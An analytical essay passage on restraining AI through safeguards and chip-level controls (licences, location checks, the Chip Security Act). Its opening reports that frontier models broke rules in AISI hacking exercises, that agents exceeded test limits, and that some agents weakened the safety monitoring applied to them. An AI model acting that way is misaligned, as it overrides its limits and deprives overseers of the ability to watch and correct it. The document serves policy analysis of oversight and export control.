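The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five sometimes broke the rules. Claude Mythos Preview did so least often, in 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1%. Rule-breaking is probably more likely in these exercises than in ordinary work, because they reward a model for finding a way past obstacles. In a separate incident, AISI found that agents had acted beyond the limits of a test in 10 of 122 runs. In October 2026 OpenAI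 reported that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring applied to them.

AI agents complicate the incentive factor, which was the best predictor in the older cases. There, makers could estimate the incentive to get around a restriction from what users would gain. With an agent, they also have to consider what its training rewards, which is harder to observe. Account bans also don't help much if the user has done nothing wrong.

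Update control still helps, at least while people can reach the system. AISI stopped all its runs and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert. But the developer must first notice the problem, and an agent can make that harder by interfering with monitoring. Limits outside the model, such as restricted accounts or limits built into chips, don't depend on the model's restraint, though an agent that is good at hacking may get past some of those too.

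### Refusing irreversible projects

Some proposals would require restraint to last far longer than the lead over open-weight models. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time to decide what kind of future it wants, a period that Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls the Long Reflection. AI systems could protect this period by refusing irreversible projects, such as giving one group permanent power or beginning to settle other star systems, until people had reached a considered decision.

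Such projects would be easier to notice than a question about a weapon, because they would take years and probably millions of requests, which would give the safeguards many chances to detect them. A jailbreak that lasted a week might give someone a dangerous recipe, but it wouldn't be enough to settle another star system. Such projects would also need factories, money and many people.

Deciding what to refuse would be much harder. Almost everything people do is irreversible to some degree, including building a dam and eradicating a disease. If an AI system refused every project with permanent effects, people would soon demand that its developer remove the restriction. If it refused only extreme cases, someone would have to define "extreme", and a group seeking permanent power could describe its project as a series of ordinary reforms.

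The people best able to attempt an irreversible project might also control the safeguards. Control over updates helps a developer restrain its users, but it doesn't restrain the developer or a government that can give the developer orders. DJI and the makers of diesel trucks used updates to remove or loosen their own restrictions. A refusal meant to bind governments and AI companies would need something to stop them from withdrawing it, and better classifiers can't do that.

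A long deliberation makes even a small risk of withdrawal serious. Suppose it takes 50 years and five developers each release one new model a year, or 250 models in all. If each release independently has a 99% chance of keeping the restriction, the chance that all 250 keep it is only about 8%, the same as in the earlier example of a restriction with a 5% yearly risk of failure. For a 90% chance that all 250 keep it, the risk of failure per release could be no more than about 1 in 2,400.

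One failure wouldn't necessarily be fatal, since the project would still take years and other people could intervene. However, the releases wouldn't really be independent. A law that bound all five developers could make each failure much less likely, but repealing it could end the restriction everywhere at once. The calculation also leaves out open-weight models, whose users could remove the refusal themselves.

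AISI and FAR.AI test safeguards with requests about weapons and hacking, and they measure resistance by the hours and dollars needed to get around them. Those tests can't show whether a refusal would survive a change in a company's management or a country's government, and many such changes would happen over 50 years.

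## Restrictions built into AI chips

People can easily copy an open-weight model, but they can't copy the chips it runs on. A leading developer may use more than 100,000 advanced AI chips to train a model, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). A restriction built into the chips could still bind someone who had removed all of the model's refusals.

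Interest in such restrictions comes mostly from concern about smuggling. The United States has limited exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but once a chip has left the exporter, officials have no reliable way to find out who has it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 chips. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

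In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over a similar scheme. The indictment alleges that inspectors saw dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers while the real ones were already in China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Engineers have proposed that chips should instead report what they are running, stop working without a fresh licence, or show roughly where they are.

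### Reporting what a chip is running

A developer could use attestation, a signed report by which a device proves what it is running, to show a regulator how much computing a training run used without handing over the model or the data. An AI chip would sign its report as other devices do, but it would also do its calculations in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter, and include a count of them in the report.

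A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching that threshold would take about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A regulator would therefore learn very little from one chip's report. It would have to add up reports from tens of thousands of chips and know which had worked on the same model. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to get harder as developers learn to spread training over several sites.

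### Licences that run out

A report doesn't stop anyone from using a chip. An operating licence would, because the chip would need a new one every so often to keep working. O'Gara and colleagues describe the main parts, which fit together as follows:

1. The chip's owner asks the licence provider, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, for permission to use the chip.
2. The provider writes a short digital licence with the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an amount of work. It signs the licence with its own secret key.
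3. The chip checks the signature. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher serial number than the last one, so that nobody can use a licence twice or on another chip.
4. A meter in the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, the ticks that pace its calculations.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets another licence.

A chip that runs 1.7 billion cycles a second completes about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles in 30 days, so a licence for that many cycles would last a month of continuous use. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can carry the licence to it on a storage device.

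Off-switches built into AI chips depend mainly on licences that expire. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no connection. With expiring licences, the provider only has to stop issuing new ones to disable a chip. Pay-TV operators had much the same advantage over their customers, who kept needing the next broadcast.

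### Finding a chip by signal delay

A location check depends on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 200t km there and back, so

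distance from the server ≤ 100t km.

A round trip of 1 ms therefore places the chip within 100 km of the server.

Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. The fastest possible reply would take 3 ms, but a real one might take 8 ms because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. An 8 ms reply would place the chips within 800 km of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away, so the reply would rule out China.

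A slow reply proves much less about where the chip is. If the reply took 40 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the server, which includes much of China, but it could also be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Showing that a chip hasn't crossed a border is also difficult. If the server is 150 km from the border, only a reply in under 1.5 ms would show this, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

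Using several servers narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Some systems draw smaller circles by assuming typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light. These are more useful for finding a chip, but they are estimates, so a regulator can't rely on them as it can on circles based on the speed of light.

The reply shows where the chip's secret key is, not necessarily where the chip is, so the method works only if the chip's owner can't read the key. It also can't locate a chip that is switched off, so Avellar and Grunewald expect it to reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

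Location checks and licences would work better together. By itself, a location check can only prompt someone to investigate, because a chip that doesn't respond might be in storage, in a data centre kept offline for security, or in China. If the chip had to pass the check to get its next licence, a smuggled chip would soon stop working, but so would an honest owner's chip that couldn't connect.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

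| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of a chip's software | In commercial use, including on AI chips | Stronger protection against the owner, and a way to cover whole training runs |
| Location checks by delay | Prototyped on Nvidia's H100 | Servers and rules, about a year of work |
| Licences added by firmware | Proposal | An update, perhaps within a year on suitable chips |
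| Licences enforced by many small circuits | Proposal | A new generation of chips |
| Enclosures that react to tampering | Proposal | One to two years of development, then about a year to produce and fit them |

Much of the first row comes from ordinary security products. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, and that Google was using similar ones to check for compromised chips in its own data centres. Intel also sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. This is similar to an operating licence, but the customers are mostly companies that have no wish to get around it.

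The estimate for firmware licences comes from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). The licences would require a chip to verify its firmware, refuse older versions and have some secure permanent memory, and public documents suggest that the H100 meets all three requirements. But a smuggler who already has an H100 would have no reason to install the licensing update. The estimate for enclosures comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which describes fitting them around existing chips together with a separate secure processor, so that tampering could make the chip destroy itself.

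Two reviews from 2026 disagree somewhat, mainly about how much location checks are worth. Avellar and Grunewald rate the delay method highly effective and not invasive, although nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that they have significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. Both reviews recommend that inspectors follow up suspicious results. Deploying the checks against real smugglers would settle the disagreement better than more ratings.

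In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 it said it would make the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, Stanciuc reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026). The tool now covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one leading developer might use for a single model. Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

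### The record of similar technology

*Secure, Governable Chips* describes the technology as promising but doesn't claim that it is ready. Commercial versions usually aren't built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and CNAS says that companies would have to strengthen them first. The amount of strengthening needed depends on who owns the chips. It is lower for a cooperative company than for one that cheats in secret, and highest for a government that openly attacks the chips.

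The report's review of similar products includes an encouraging example, the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a security module that has largely held up against attack. The later CNAS paper calls it highly reliable and contrasts it with the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency encryption device with a built-in back door for officials. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is a less encouraging precedent, because miners removed it with software.

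Rohlf doubts that the iPhone is a useful precedent for export controls. A government trying to use restricted AI chips would spend far more than anyone who wants to jailbreak a phone, so designers should assume that it will find and use any flaw. Flaws would also be harder to fix than in ordinary software, because the attacker would have the chips. Rohlf concludes that the restriction mechanism must be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

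A government could justify spending heavily to break the restrictions on AI chips. Suppose it wants 100,000 restricted chips and values each at $20,000 more than the best chip it can buy freely, a total of $2 billion. It could pay $100 million for a class break, a single method that works on every chip. That is 50 times the highest price Zerodium offered for an iPhone flaw, but only $1,000 per chip. If each chip also needed separate work, that work would have to cost more than $19,000 per chip before the total cost exceeded the benefit.

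Both governments and hobbyists attack iPhones, but governments mostly do so from a distance, whereas the owner of an AI chip can take it to a laboratory. Rohlf is therefore probably right that the Secure Enclave's record is weak evidence that restrictions on an AI chip could resist a state, though it is better evidence that they could resist a smuggling company.

"Nearly perfect" seems too strict a standard, however. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be valuable even if some people evade it, as long as evading it raises their costs. A smuggler who loses a tenth of every shipment, or must pay for skilled work on each chip, will deliver fewer chips for the same money. Whether that is enough depends on how many chips the buyer needs. Training a leading model requires many chips, unlike making a weapon from a recipe, which only has to leak once.

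Suppliers can also keep control of chips by not handing them over. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two policy researchers, argued in a commentary for CNAS that America should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them, because sales reduce America's lead for little benefit. Like the user of a hosted model, a customer who rents a chip over the internet has no chip to open. The provider would still have to know who the customer really was. American policy is moving the other way. The Commerce Department has new rules on remote access, and Congress wants to restrict Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

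### Making every chip a separate job

Designers can partly answer Rohlf by making the restrictions on each chip harder to bypass. The unique keys that Rohlf recommends would help, but Petrie's more ambitious proposal would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through each chip. Each block would control a simple but essential step, such as passing data in the right direction, and would separately check for a valid licence. It would start with no allowance each time the chip was switched on and stop performing its step when the allowance ran out, causing the chip to produce faulty results.

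This is practical because each block needs only about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks contain no secret worth extracting, because they need only the licence provider's public key to check a signature.

An attacker would have to defeat many blocks without damaging the chip, whereas attackers of computer systems usually need only one way in. If an attacker had a 99% chance of defeating each block cleanly and needed to defeat 1,000 of them, the chance of ending up with a working chip would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, assuming the blocks fail independently. But identical blocks could share a flaw, just as ten DNA suppliers with the same software would accept the same dangerous orders. Petrie therefore suggests using several designs that depend on different kinds of cryptography.

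The proposed blocks are meant to withstand a secret project with $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips, or up to $100,000 per chip. Nobody has built the blocks, so the case that they would resist such an attack rests on their design, not on test results. The design also makes the provider's signing keys extremely valuable. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

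Detecting tampering may be cheaper than preventing it. CNAS suggests that companies could make chips tamper-evident, so that an attempt to open one leaves a permanent mark, before trying to make them tamper-proof. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to provide adequate hardware security.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a customer had altered or sold 10% of its chips, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only 1% were affected, a similar chance of finding one would require a sample of about 300. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a variation in which the customer must return randomly chosen chips at short notice. Attestation would make inspections more reliable, because a dummy server with a copied sticker can't sign a random number.

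Detection depends on customers who will let inspectors in and have something to lose, such as a cloud company in Malaysia that wants more chips next year. A government that has already received smuggled chips does not meet these conditions, and finding out that it has them won't bring them back. AI also makes software flaws easier to find, which favours measures that force an attacker to physically tamper with each chip.

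### The Chip Security Act

American law already punishes illegal exports, but it doesn't require the chips themselves to enforce the rules. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters before the bill's introduction that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence.

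The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, concentrates on tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026:

- Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The first version of the bill allowed 180 days.
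- The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic inspections would qualify, and location checks by signal are only one of about four options.
- Also within a year, the department would have to issue a rule on reporting. Companies would have to tell it when a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was where it should be, or showed signs of tampering.
- The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if it chose to.

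The bill could therefore lead to anything from chips that respond to a server every day to occasional visits from an auditor. Rehman objects that periodic inspections aren't necessarily random, and that a customer who knows the date can prepare. The stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for four years, by which time today's chips would be several generations old.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

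Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. But less than three weeks later, the company made its own location tool compulsory for some customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It is fairer to criticize tracking as untested, because a tool that works for customers who want to prove where their chips are may not work against customers who don't.

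The bill now looks likely to become law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave what Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes as a significant endorsement. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congressional leaders had already agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

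| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict remote use |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines |

As of 4 December the leaders hadn't released the final text, so the deadlines could still differ from those in the committee's version.

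### How chips score on the six factors

| Factor | Location checks | Expiring licences |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Medium: most owners have nothing to hide, but a few buyers would gain a lot | Medium, for the same reason |
| Update control | Medium: an owner can keep a chip offline | High: a chip without a new licence stops |
| Tamper resistance | Medium on today's chips | Medium in firmware, high if security blocks work as designed |
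| Legal backing | Low now, medium or high if the defence bill passes | Low |
| Concentration | High, but at risk | High, but at risk |
| Error rate | Not known | Not known |

Users' incentive to get around a restriction was the best predictor in the older cases, but the incentive score for AI chips is probably too favourable to the restrictions. The score is based on how many users want to get around a restriction and roughly what they gain, so a government with a billion dollars to spend gets the same score as a few determined gamers.

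Licences backed by strong hardware most resemble pay-TV cards, which eventually resisted attack even though people had a strong incentive to break them. But pay-TV operators achieved this only after years of broken cards, and the pirates they faced had to make a profit. The first version of a chip lock would probably have flaws too. Manufacturers could correct some of these flaws in the next generation, as carmakers did with immobilisers, but anyone with enough flawed chips could keep using them.

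Whether honest customers tolerate the lock could depend on how often it wrongly flags them. O'Gara and colleagues list false positives as an open research question for location checks. If a regulator checked a million chips a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would have 1,000 false alarms daily. Repeating the check would clear most false alarms caused by temporary network congestion, but not those caused by a data centre's permanently indirect network connection. The Commerce Department's export office, which already lacks staff and modern technology, couldn't investigate them all.

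A wrongly refused licence is worse, because it stops the chip. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each and two licences per block per day, or 2 billion licences a day. If one in a million failed, 2,000 blocks a day would lack permission, and each could spoil the work of a whole chip until a second attempt succeeded. These failures would noticeably affect a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

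Buyers must also trust whoever issues the licences, because an off-switch that works against smugglers would work equally well against a legitimate foreign customer in a diplomatic quarrel. This worry would remain even if the switch made no errors. Similarly, users who objected to Apple's plan to scan photos were more afraid of what governments might demand than of false matches.

### Buyers who turn to other makers

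Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a handful of firms and governments could put a restriction into nearly all of them. But Rohlf points out that the restriction offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, since buyers will take the easiest route to the computing they need, which could be a less powerful chip without the restriction.

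China is trying to make such chips and has objected to the American ones. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

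The summons suggests that even the prospect of a lock can deter buyers, or at least give a government an argument for buying domestic chips. The effect on Nvidia's sales is hard to estimate because American export bans were already pushing Chinese customers towards other makers. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, yet it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter, Faisal reports.

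A lock could also help American chipmakers keep some customers. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that if regulators trusted the lock, they might allow sales they would otherwise forbid. Buyers would then choose between a better American chip with restrictions and a worse chip without them. That choice favours the American chip only while its lead is large. The MATCH Act is meant to protect that lead by restricting the machines that rival manufacturers need. This would slow the arrival of unrestricted substitutes, but it would also give China another reason to develop its own.
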